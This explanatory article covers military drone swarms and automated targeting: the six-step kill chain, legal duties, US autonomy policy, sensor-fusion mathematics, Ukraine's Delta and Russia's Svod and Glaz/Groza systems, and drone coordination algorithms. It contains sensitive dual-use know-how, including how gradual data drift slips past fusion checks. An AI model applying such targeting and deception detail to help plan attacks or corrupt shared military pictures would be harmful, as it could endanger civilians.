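# Drone swarms and automated targeting through shared battlefield software: how they work, their limits and their oversight

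## The kill chain, drone swarms and the terms used

A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles that coordinate their actions with little human steering. Automated targeting is the use of software for some of the work between noticing an object and striking it, such as recognising the object, proposing it as a target or choosing a weapon. Armed forces are joining the two through battlefield software that merges reports from many sensors into a shared picture, a continually updated record of what is where that many units can see. The best-known American program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

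### The six steps of an attack

American forces divide an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), together called a kill chain. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

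In the edition before its May 2026 revision, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has a chapter on what each step needs and what it passes on to the next. The revision adds requirements on limiting harm to civilians, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

In a hypothetical example, a truck carrying rocket tubes has been firing on a town from somewhere in a wooded valley, and a commander sends drones to look for it.

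To find the launcher, the force needs orders about which targets matter most and a plan of where to look. Under the doctrine, commanders should not send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect. One camera picks up a warm shape the size of a truck under the trees. This step produces only a possible target that deserves a closer look. To fix the target, the force turns more sensors on the same spot, perhaps taking them away from other work, until it has identified the object and located it precisely enough to attack. A second drone comes in lower and its camera shows the rocket tubes. If the camera had shown a timber lorry, the chain would have ended there. Staff also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed, since that determines how quickly the remaining steps must happen.

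The launcher then drives off. Tracking means watching it continuously and updating its track, the record of one object's estimated position, movement and identity, and of how certain these estimates are. If the launcher disappears into a tunnel and a truck comes out at the far end, someone has to establish again that it is the same vehicle. Under the doctrine, the process then returns to "fix", and possibly to "find".

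"Target" can be the longest step. A person or software nominates the launcher, meaning proposes an attack on it. Staff check the nomination against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders governing when troops may use force). They estimate the damage to anything nearby, choose an available weapon suited to the effect they want, and obtain approval. Engaging the launcher then requires another confirmation that it is hostile and an order that the weapon's operator has received and understood. Damage assessment follows the strike. It is a judgement of what the weapon hit and with what effect, and it requires new images and a statement, made before the strike, of the result the commander wanted. It may lead to a recommendation to strike again.

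The steps can overlap. An armed drone whose own camera picks up the launcher may complete "find" and "fix" almost together. According to the doctrine, a shorter cycle also brings more risk because it leaves less time for coordination. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes an attempt to kill Saddam Hussein on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m. a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood; at 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. The bomber hit the reported location within about an hour, but that speed did not help establish who was there. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

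### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict places three duties on people who plan and carry out attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. States that are not party to it, including the United States, accept the core of the duties as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution is the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not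 military or that the harm would be excessive.

In the case of the rocket launcher, distinction depends mostly on the "fix" step and on the second look before engagement. Proportionality is harder to judge from sensor data. Suppose the launcher stops beside a farmhouse with a family inside. The expected harm to the family is the same whether the launcher is about to fire on the town or has broken down with its tubes empty, but the military advantage of destroying it differs greatly, so the legality of the strike may differ too. A camera can locate the house but can't show how much the target matters to the commander's plan. Precaution applies throughout, up to the last moment anyone can stop the weapon.

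### Four things called swarms

Groups with the same number of drones can work together in different ways. In a civilian example, ten drones might have to search ten strips of hillside for a missing walker.

When drones are piloted individually, ten aircraft need ten pilots and ten radio links, and the pilots must talk to each other to coordinate. If one drone crashes, the strip of ground it was searching stays unsearched until a pilot notices and takes it over. This arrangement needs many people. In Ukraine, each drone operator also relies on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI.

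A drone light show needs very few people to run it. Intel, which ran a business in such shows, advertised hundreds or thousands of "preprogrammed drones flying in unison" under one pilot. Its display for the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics used 1,218 drones, then a world record. Designers work out the flight paths in advance. Drones programmed this way could sweep the hillside neatly if nothing unexpected happened, but none would change course for someone waving.

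In single operator, multi-platform control, one person directs several drones through software, typically by drawing areas or routes on a map and leaving the flying to autopilots. RUSI considers this the best description of current technology. Each drone may react to some events on its own, such as by taking another route or turning back when it meets jamming, but the operator and the ground station still divide the work among the drones. If a drone drops out, the operator has to reassign its task, which is impossible when the radio link fails.

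In the strict sense, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and coordinate their actions without a human steering each one. If one of the drones searching the hillside were lost, those nearby would detect its absence and divide its strip among themselves. Suppose instead that the ten drones lose contact with the operator and with one another, and each picks a strip at random. The chance that all ten miss a given strip is (9/10)^10, or about 35%, so on average three or four strips go unsearched while others are searched two or three times. If the drones could still share which strips they had taken, they would cover all ten.

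Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could*, base their definition on the same contrast. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator directs all 500 in scripted formations, and each drone goes after a nearby enemy. The Red drones assess the situation jointly and assign one drone to each target, using short-range links that keep working when the enemy jams their connection to headquarters. Bates and Quick count only Red as a swarm. They also exclude groups that follow a designated lead drone, since losing the leader can break up the group. By that standard, they had not seen a true drone swarm anywhere. Bates runs a company that licenses the kind of distributed software the article urges the Pentagon to buy, so that finding calls for some caution, but the distinction is technically sound.

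Official usage is looser. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office, describes swarm technologies as coordinating from three to thousands of drones with limited need for human attention. It lists aerial light shows among the simple missions swarms can already perform. A government announcement of a "swarm" may therefore refer to almost any of these arrangements except a mass of individually piloted drones.

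### Swarm experiments from 2006 to 2016

Experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were already called swarms in 2006. Military interest at the time centred on protecting supply convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan from roadside bombs. According to RUSI, the experiments took weeks to plan and used small numbers of drones, which received data from a computer on the ground. The drones cooperated to some extent in keeping watch, but they could not process much data on board and so depended on that computer. RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy.

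On 27 August 2015 a team at the Naval Postgraduate School in California flew 50 drones at once, five weeks after setting a record of 30. RUSI reports that the drones flew from one ground control station, and the school adds that two operators managed them as two sub-swarms of 25. The drones exchanged information by radio and performed what the school called basic leader-follower behaviours. This was an advance on the MIT work in the number of drones and the communication among them. But the drones followed leaders rather than deciding jointly, and their onboard computers were still weak. RUSI dates the change to the same year, when the chip company Nvidia released a compact processor, the TX1, and researchers published YOLO, a method that more than doubled the speed at which software could recognise objects in images.

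The best-known demonstration followed in October 2016, when three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. MIT engineering students had originally designed the drones. *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration* reports that the group showed collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". William Roper, who directed the office in charge, called the drones a "collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". He said the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or were lost.

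If Roper's description is accurate, Perdix comes close to the strict definition, which is hard to reconcile with Bates and Quick's statement nine years later that nobody had a true swarm. They do not discuss Perdix. The announcement describes only flight and group behaviour. It reports no search for objects on the ground, no recognition of targets and no use of weapons, so the demonstration covered none of the six steps in the kill chain. Staying in formation after losing a member is also a simpler problem than agreeing on what a blurred shape under the trees is. The hobbyist and open-source autopilot software that matured over the same years was also put to military use, most famously in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025.

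### Degrees of human involvement

How well drones coordinate is separate from how much say a person has over their attacks. Human approval means a person decides to allow a particular attack before it happens. Under human supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. If there is neither, nobody takes part between switching the system on and the strike. Academic writers often speak of a human "in the loop" for approval and "on the loop" for supervision.

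If the operator does nothing, a drone that needs approval to fire on the rocket launcher will wait, and the chance is lost if the launcher drives away. A supervised drone will fire unless somebody intervenes. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, the drone that needs approval is not authorised to fire, while the supervised drone becomes unsupervised unless its designers made it stop on losing contact.

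U.S. policy classifies weapon systems by who selects the target. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from its operator. This includes supervised systems, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. How closely connected the targets in a group must be is one of several points in dispute.

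A semi-autonomous weapon can still be highly automated. Under the directive, it may search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Software can therefore handle most of the tasks in five of the kill chain's six steps, and some in the sixth, without making the weapon autonomous under the American definition.

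The same aircraft can also fall on either side of the line. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which is human approval. Nobody could tell which arrangement was in force by looking at the drone, because it depends on settings and orders, which can change much faster than hardware.

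### Automating the drone and the software separately

The directive treats autonomy as a property of the weapon. In a networked force, much of the target selection may happen in the targeting software, which uses the shared picture to propose targets, match weapons to them and assign tasks. Either the weapon or the software can be automatic when the other is not.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar transmitters and attacks them by itself. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The Harpy would select its own targets even if a crew chose its flight area on a paper map.

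In the reverse case, software nominates the target and recommends the weapon, and a pilot flies there and releases the bomb by hand. The aircraft is not autonomous, and nothing about it would reveal that software had started the process. American operations against Iran in 2026 show the scale at which this could matter. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces used AI tools to help hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, 1,000 of them within 24 hours. Central Command described the tools as a way to manage enormous amounts of data quickly, but that description does not show how many of the targets were nominated by software.

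Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it arguably excludes software that only makes recommendations. Members of the US House of Representatives moved to fill this gap in June 2026 with a draft defence bill. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons.

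When both halves are automatic, it matters a good deal at what stage a human approves the attack. An officer at a screen may approve an attack on the rocket launcher, which the software represents as a track consisting of a position, time, label and degree of certainty. Ten minutes later a drone arrives over the valley, out of radio contact, and its camera shows two trucks. The officer approved the track, so the drone's own recognition software has to determine which truck it refers to.

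## How many sensors become one shared picture

The track that the officer approved came from sensor fusion, which merges reports from several sensors into one estimate. The methods are much the same for a rocket launcher, a car at a junction and a lost walker, and many come from open research. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, explains the standard methods.

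### From a sighting to a track

Suppose several drones are again searching a hillside for a missing walker. One camera picks up a warm shape, and software marks it as a possible person. To convert the shape's place in the image into a position on the ground, the software combines the drone's own position, the direction of the camera and the height of the terrain. An error in any of these makes the calculated position less accurate. If the shape is 2 kilometres away and the camera's heading is wrong by one degree, the position will be about 35 metres off.

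The report therefore needs an estimate of its error. Gammelli and colleagues stress that it also needs the time of the measurement, not just the time of sending. If a bad radio link delays a message by ten minutes, software that has the time of the camera's measurement can insert the report at that point and recalculate what followed. Without that time, it would treat the walker's position from ten minutes ago as current.

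Next, the software checks whether the report matches something already on the map. It predicts where each existing track would be at the time of the report, usually by assuming a steady speed, and compares the report's distance from that position with their combined uncertainty. If the typical combined error is 20 metres in each direction, a report 50 metres away scores (50/20)² = 6.25 and one 70 metres away scores 12.25. A common cut-off is 9.21, because 99% of true matches should score less than that. The report at 50 metres could therefore be the same walker, while the one at 70 metres probably isn't. A report that matches nothing may start a new track, which stays provisional until more detections confirm it. If a track receives no new reports, the software keeps predicting its position for a while, with growing uncertainty, and then deletes it.

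When a report matches, the software updates the estimate. If the track puts the walker 100 metres along a path with a typical error of 10 metres, and a new report gives 130 metres with a typical error of 20, the software weights each by one divided by its squared error, so the track counts four times as much as the report. The new estimate is 106 metres, with a typical error of about 9. Even a poor report improves a good estimate, as long as their errors are unrelated.

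The drones can share their findings in several ways. Sending all the raw readings to one computer gives the best estimate, but it takes a lot of radio capacity and makes everything depend on that computer. Alternatively, each drone can keep its own tracks and send only those to a common centre, or neighbouring drones can exchange and average their estimates without a centre. Finished tracks need the least radio capacity, but they also give the receiver the least opportunity to correct an earlier mistake, because the image behind the track stays on the drone.

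### Combining evidence about what an object is

Position is only part of a track. The software or its users also have to judge what the object is, and the standard way to combine evidence on such a question is Bayes' rule. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report would be if the object were military than if it were not.

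Suppose 10 of the 100 trucks in a valley are military, and a drone's software labels 90% of the military trucks and 10% of the civilian ones as military. It produces nine correct labels and nine false ones, so a truck labelled military has a 50% chance of being military. The same result follows from the odds. Before the label, the odds that a given truck is military are 1 to 9. The label is nine times as likely for a military truck as for a civilian one, so it multiplies those odds by nine, which makes them even.

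A second report of the same strength, from a sensor whose errors are independent of the first's, raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Weak clues can also add up. Three independent reports, each only three times as likely if the object is a military truck as if it isn't, would raise the chance from 10% to 75%. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from Ukrainian command posts, describes how a regiment used Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, to piece together scattered sightings that meant little separately and find a hidden Russian artillery crew.

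Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first. The drone's sighting reached the map through both its own unit and a neighbouring one, and the software counts it as two sightings. It multiplies the odds by nine again, raising the probability from 50% to 90% without any new evidence. Another copy would raise it to almost 99%.

Two reports about the same truck are independent if, given what the truck actually is, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Good independent reports will still usually agree, because both depend on what the truck is. Once the first report is in, a copy of it should have a likelihood ratio of 1, because the copy will arrive whether or not the truck is military.

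Many real cases fall in between. Two drones may run the same recognition software and film the same truck from a similar angle, so whatever misled one is likely to mislead the other. The second drone might repeat a correct "military" label 95% of the time, and a mistaken one on a civilian truck 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the second label is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the chance that the truck is military rises from 50% to about 61%. Software that assumed the two labels were independent would show 90%.

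### How to avoid counting evidence twice

A receiver can avoid counting the same sighting twice if every report carries an identifier for the original sighting. This becomes harder once units pass on conclusions rather than sightings, because each conclusion may already include another unit's. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) uses the term "data incest" for the error that results when a receiver multiplies such conclusions together as if they were independent.

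If the receiver knows the route that information took, it can subtract the overlap. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with five members. Members 3 and 4 have both used the estimates of members 1 and 2, and member 5 hears from all four. Member 5 adds the estimates of 3 and 4 and subtracts those of 1 and 2, so that each piece of evidence counts once. If the link from member 2 to member 5 disappears, member 5 can't remove the overlap exactly, because it no longer receives one of the estimates it needs to subtract. A broken radio link can therefore cause double counting as well as missing data.

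Another solution is for each drone to send only what its latest measurements added to its estimate, instead of the whole estimate. Gammelli and colleagues show that a ground station adding up these increments from two drones gets exactly the answer it would have calculated from their raw data. But the drones and the ground station must all start from the same earlier estimate, and the measurements must be independent.

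When nobody knows how much two estimates overlap, engineers can use a cautious rule called covariance intersection. It merges two position estimates, A and B, as follows:

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

P_A and P_B are covariance matrices, tables that describe how large the errors in each estimate may be and in which directions. P is the matrix for the merged estimate, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures how much information the estimate contains. Ordinary fusion adds the information in A to the information in B, while covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two.

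*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates each have a variance (squared typical error) of 1. If their errors are independent, merging them correctly halves the variance to 0.5. If both contain the same error, merging them doesn't reduce the variance. Covariance intersection, a method for merging estimates when the correlation between their errors is unknown, gives a variance of 1 however it weights the two. This is correct when the errors are the same but higher than necessary when they are independent.

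The rule can still improve the estimate when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose one drone is accurate to 1 metre north to south but only 10 metres east to west, and another has the opposite pattern. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a typical error of about 1.4 metres in each direction, compared with 1.0 metre if the software assumed the drones' errors were independent. A similar rule for the truck would give each of the two reports half its weight, leaving the chance at 50%. This caution also reduces the weight of reports that really are independent, so a search team might take longer to act on two separate sightings of the walker.

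### Old data, mismatched coordinates and swapped identities

A picture built from independent reports can still mislead if the reports are out of date. Half an hour after a sighting, a person walking at 4 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 2 kilometres of it, an area of more than 12 square kilometres. Unless the display shows the report's age, the marker on the map looks as precise as it did at the start. Some reports go out of date faster than others. A trench will probably be in the same place next month, but a truck may have moved within ten minutes. In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli relates an argument by Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, that human decisions stop being meaningful if people do not know where information came from or how current it was.

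Coordinates can also cause errors, because latitude and longitude identify a point only within a particular reference system. At Greenwich in London, satellite receivers show zero longitude about 100 metres east of the historic meridian line. If two units plot the same vehicle in different systems without converting, the map may show two vehicles. If the same faulty conversion affects every report, the reports will agree with one another, and averaging them will not remove the error.

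Tracking software can also swap the identities of two objects. Gammelli and colleagues describe two pedestrians whose paths cross so closely that either could account for the next detection. Software that simply picks the best overall match may swap them. It can instead blend the possible matches according to their probability, or keep several versions of events open until later sightings show which is right. Colour and other features of appearance also help, though less if the objects look alike. If the rocket launcher passes a timber lorry under the trees, the two tracks may swap. The lorry would then carry the launcher's label, its history and the certainty that earlier images of the launcher had rightly established. An officer who sees only the track would have no sign of the error.

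Some information never enters the shared picture. On the screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw, green frames marked Russian equipment, blue frames marked Ukrainian forces and orange frames marked cases where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier. They mention no colour for civilians. Delta may well hold civilian data elsewhere, but software that considers only friend and foe can overstate the chance that a vehicle is hostile. Suppose ten vehicles are on a road, one hostile, one friendly and eight civilian, and a check shows that one vehicle is not the friendly one. The chance that it is hostile is one in nine, or 11%, but software that considers only friend and foe would put it at 100%. Later evidence cannot correct this error, because the software gave civilians zero probability at the start and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability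 of zero.

Civilians are also harder to track on a map than soldiers. Friendly units report their own positions, and sensors search for the enemy, but a family returning to its farmhouse doesn't report its position to anyone. An empty spot on the map may mean that a drone searched the area and detected no one, or that no drone has searched it.

### Ukraine's Delta

Delta began as a way to reduce delays in targeting. In 2014, volunteers fighting Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine started using drones to find targets for artillery. According to Méheut and Konovalova, the information passed through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time guns could fire. The volunteers' group, Aerorozvidka, responded with a shared digital map. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the start of development to 2016,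 while CEPA, another think tank, dates the early system to 2015. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the group, says NATO paid for the work in the hope of moving Ukraine towards NATO's way of coordinating forces.

For years the Ukrainian army mostly used paper maps and radios. That changed when Russia invaded in 2022 and Honchar used Delta in Kyiv to combine intelligence with tips from civilians who saw tanks passing their houses. That summer the military's headquarters deployed Delta against Russian forces in the south, and The Japan Times (2022) reported that officials and vetted bystanders could add information. The defence ministry took over development in 2023. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025), Denys Shmyhal signed an order in August 2025 extending Delta to all levels of the armed forces as their only tool for exchanging operational data.

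The inputs now include drone video, commercial satellite images, radio intercepts, networks of microphones, fixed cameras, reports from scouts and intelligence from allies. Civilians can send sightings through a chatbot called eVorog, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Staff at centres in eight cities along the front combine this material.

People still do much of the fusion. Operators watch live video and place markers on the map. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, software put a frame around a running soldier, but a duty officer entered the coordinates, which created a marker that every unit nearby could see. In about 2024, according to CSIS, soldiers were contributing information on more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Around the same time, the ministry reported that Avengers, its software for recognising equipment in video, was detecting about 12,000 pieces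 a week, less than a tenth of that rate. The 600,000 figure probably includes many repeated sightings of the same objects, so keeping track of sources is important.

Delta records a classification, an image and source information for each object on the map, and users can contact whoever reported it. An officer who suspects that two markers represent the same vehicle can ask, but this takes time and depends on someone suspecting a duplicate. Delta also never deletes data. Clicking on a howitzer shows when someone first saw it, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which units did so, which helps the next unit avoid striking a wreck. Because old data stays in the system, users need filters and dates to separate it from the current picture.

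Other tools have been built around the map. Drone crews use Mission Control, which looks like a spreadsheet, to book flights by time, place and purpose so that they do not jam one another. Around 2024, they were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month. UA DroneID helps units tell Ukrainian drones from Russian ones. Delta Tube and Vezha carry live video, and a messaging service can alert a unit when a certain type of object appears in a chosen area. Officials are preparing to let commanders test SPECTR, an AI assistant that answers questions using data from Delta and other software. One battalion's chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery round had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate, and it does not cover accuracy.

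Around 2024, CSIS found that many units relied on Kropyva as well as Delta. Kropyva, a program popular with artillery crews, exchanged data with Delta but was not fully integrated with it. Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, may have overstated Delta's reach when he told the Senate in May 2026 that it joins every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. Delta's servers are abroad, out of reach of most Russian strikes, so troops need an internet connection to use it, often through Starlink satellites. By comparison, the American Maven Smart System was built mainly for intelligence and targeting, not for running large numbers of drones.

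Delta's links to NATO systems have developed through trials. In 2023 it proved compatible with 15 command systems from 10 countries and able to exchange data over Link 16, the network that F-16 fighters use. At CWIX, a NATO exercise for finding faults in data exchange, Delta was tested on five standards in 13 areas in 2024, up from one standard in one area in 2019. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024) describes three Ukrainian representatives taking part. Delta also sent the positions of friendly forces to TOPAZ, the Polish system that controls some of the howitzers Ukraine uses. Even so, a NATO spokeswoman told Janes in January 2025 that the alliance had not adopted Delta.

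Individual members are now seeking access to Delta. Safronov (2026), in *Bundeswehr Shows Interest in Ukrainian DELTA Situational Awareness System*, reported that the German army had tried Delta in drone exercises. A week later Germany signed a letter of intent to use and help develop it, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026). The two countries still have to agree on practical and legal terms. Delta's chief technology officer told Allison (2026), in *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*, that other countries are on a waiting list and that Ukraine plans to share the source code and regular updates with its partners. He expects the first foreign users to test the system rather than depend on it. Germany will receive no Ukrainian combat data, so its forces will start with an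 empty map and have to fill it from their own sensors.

### Russia's Svod and Glaz/Groza

Russia spent about twenty years trying to build a single automated command system for its whole military. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes a shift during the war towards smaller programs for particular tasks. In early 2025, Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in such software, citing Delta as the example.

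Svod, Russia's official answer to Delta, was announced by defence minister Andrei Belousov in August 2025. It is meant to give everyone from platoon commanders upwards one protected source of maps, weather reports, satellite images and information about what is happening on the ground and in the air. According to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025), Belousov said a combat trial with the "Center" group of forces had succeeded. There is reason to wait for other evidence, because an earlier tactical system with much the same aim went into production by 2018 and then suffered from unreliable data links, patchy integration and little resistance to jamming.

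*Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a short paper from C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, describes Svod's intent as very similar to Delta's. According to the paper, the "AI" in Svod appears mainly to filter data and rank targets. Like Delta, Svod will work only as well as its connections allow, and heavy jamming could quickly remove its advantage.

Glaz/Groza is narrower and more widely used. Anonymous developers created it in 2023 to correct artillery fire. A drone operator uses Glaz to mark an object in the drone's video. Glaz calculates the object's coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet running Groza, which shows the target on a map and calculates firing data for the guns. The operator marks where the first round landed, and the crew adjusts. According to CSIS, this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Later versions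 also let units reserve radio frequencies and plan drone routes, much as Mission Control does in Delta.

Glaz/Groza's basic workflow involves hardly any sensor fusion. A target may come from one crew's view of one object, so it is unlikely to be counted twice, but another sensor is also unlikely to reveal a mistake. Delta can bring in more sources, which allows reports to be corroborated but also makes it easier to think they confirm each other when they don't.

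### How a false picture can stay consistent

An enemy has reason to steal data from shared maps or tamper with them. In early 2025, a doctored version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used for navigation, secretly sent out their locations and files, though the map itself stayed correct. Militarnyi's *Hackers Breach Russian Glaz/Groza Combat Control System* reported that in a later breach of Groza, hackers replaced part of the map with Ukrainian flags and slogans, so anyone who opened it could see that something was wrong.

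Gradual errors are much harder to notice. Suppose a team surveys a hillside every day with drones that take their positions from one reference station, and the station's position drifts by a metre a day. The software compares each new report with its current estimate and accepts any difference below about 60 metres, as in the search for the walker. It therefore accepts each one-metre shift and updates its estimate to match. After ten weeks the map is 70 metres out, an error the software would have rejected if it had appeared in a single day. Comparing the drones' reports with one another doesn't reveal the error either, because they all use the same faulty reference.

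An adversary who patiently distorts sensor data could have the same effect on a military picture. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Oktenli considers this plausible in a war where both sides spend months learning to deceive each other's sensors, but cites no confirmed case. A tamper-proof log would show which sensors agreed and the software's confidence level at each step. The log could look orderly even if the sensor data were false, because it records what the system received. Oktenli therefore treats ensuring sound inputs as a separate obligation from keeping good records.

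Researchers are developing ways to judge how far to trust each member of a network. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) proposes one for vehicles that share what they detect, and tests it on 688 cases in which false reports add objects to the shared picture or remove them. In the main comparison, ten frames of genuine data come before ten frames of false data. This tests the method against a sudden change in behaviour, but does not show how well it would work against a distortion spread over weeks.

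The survey team could find its error by measuring a landmark whose position it knows from another source. A military network needs a similar check by a sensor or person whose position, map and labels do not come from the network. Adding more drones to the network would not help, because they would compare their observations with the same wrong map.

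## How drones coordinate, and what failing links do

Even with a correct map, the drones need a way to divide the work, and to divide it again when one crashes or the situation changes. Open research on this mostly uses civilian problems, such as mapping fires or delivering medicine after a disaster.

### Central control, leaders and neighbours

Suppose ten drones are mapping the edge of a wildfire. Under central control, each drone sends its position and observations to one computer, usually on the ground, and receives instructions from it. The computer has information from all ten drones, so it can work out an efficient plan, but all the radio traffic passes through one place. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on very small drones, reports that delays grow in proportion to the size of the group and that the messages of large groups can use up the available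 radio capacity. If one drone crashes, the computer can assign its stretch of the fire to another. If the computer or its radio fails, all ten drones stop receiving instructions.

In a leader-follower group, the operator guides one drone and the others hold positions relative to it. This takes few messages because the followers need little more than the leader's position and course. Losing a follower leaves a gap in the formation, but losing the leader leaves the followers without a route. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) describes this dependence as a serious weakness. Designers can appoint several leaders, or put one in charge of each cluster of drones, which *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) classes as hierarchical control. They can also have the remaining drones elect a replacement, one of the compromises listed in *Vision-and-Language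 Navigation for UAVs* (2026). However, an election also takes messages, and a group that has split in two may elect two leaders.

In a decentralised group, every drone runs the same rules and exchanges messages with those nearby. A crash removes one camera and a few links, but it splits the group if the lost drone was the only connection between two parts. Information also takes time to spread, and until it does, drones work from different data. If each of them then calculates the best plan for the whole group, the plans can conflict, as *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

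Experts disagree on which arrangement copes better with large numbers of drones. The review of very small drones favours decentralised groups, because local messages avoid the bottleneck at the centre. Bates and Quick want the Pentagon to buy distributed systems but consider central control easier to scale up. Both views could be right if the first is about radio traffic and the second about engineering effort. Adding an eleventh drone to a central system takes one more link to a computer that already works, while software that keeps many separate records consistent is hard to write. Bates and Quick interviewed 25 US Army officers and civilian modernisation staff, who all blamed limited bandwidth for the lack of a dependable shared picture at the front. Bates and Quick themselves think more bandwidth would only let devices depend on a distant cloud server, which is another single point that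 can fail.

### Agreeing on a number

Without a centre, drones need another way to arrive at a common value. The simplest method, called consensus, has each drone repeatedly move its own estimate part of the way towards those of its neighbours, meaning the drones it can reach by radio. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give the standard update:

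x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + ε Σ_j [x_j(k) − x_i(k)]

Here x_i(k) is drone i's estimate after k exchanges, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and the weight ε determines how far the estimate moves.

Three drones are flying in a line along the fire. The middle one can reach both of the others, which can't reach each other. Their estimates of the length of the burning edge are 10, 20 and 60 kilometres, and the weight is 1/3. After one exchange:

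- First drone: 10 + (20 − 10)/3 = 13.3
- Middle drone: 20 + (10 − 20)/3 + (60 − 20)/3 = 30
- Third drone: 60 + (20 − 60)/3 = 46.7

The three estimates still average 30. A second exchange gives 18.9, 30 and 41.1, and after ten exchanges all three are within half a kilometre of 30. Information from each end of the line has reached the other, although those two drones never exchanged a message.

Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that the method works in any connected network if the weight is less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any member has. In this line, the limit is 1/2. Larger weights can make the estimates overshoot: two drones with estimates of 10 and 20 and a weight of 1, for example, would swap values forever.

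The shape of the network determines how fast the estimates converge. In the line of three, the remaining disagreement shrinks by a third with each exchange after the first. In a line of ten drones with the same weight, the slowest-fading part of the disagreement would take about 21 exchanges to halve. A few long-distance links greatly speed convergence. For a network of 1,000 members with ten neighbours each, Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that random long links can raise the measure that governs speed more than 1,500-fold. But long links are the hardest for drones to maintain, because radio signals weaken with distance.

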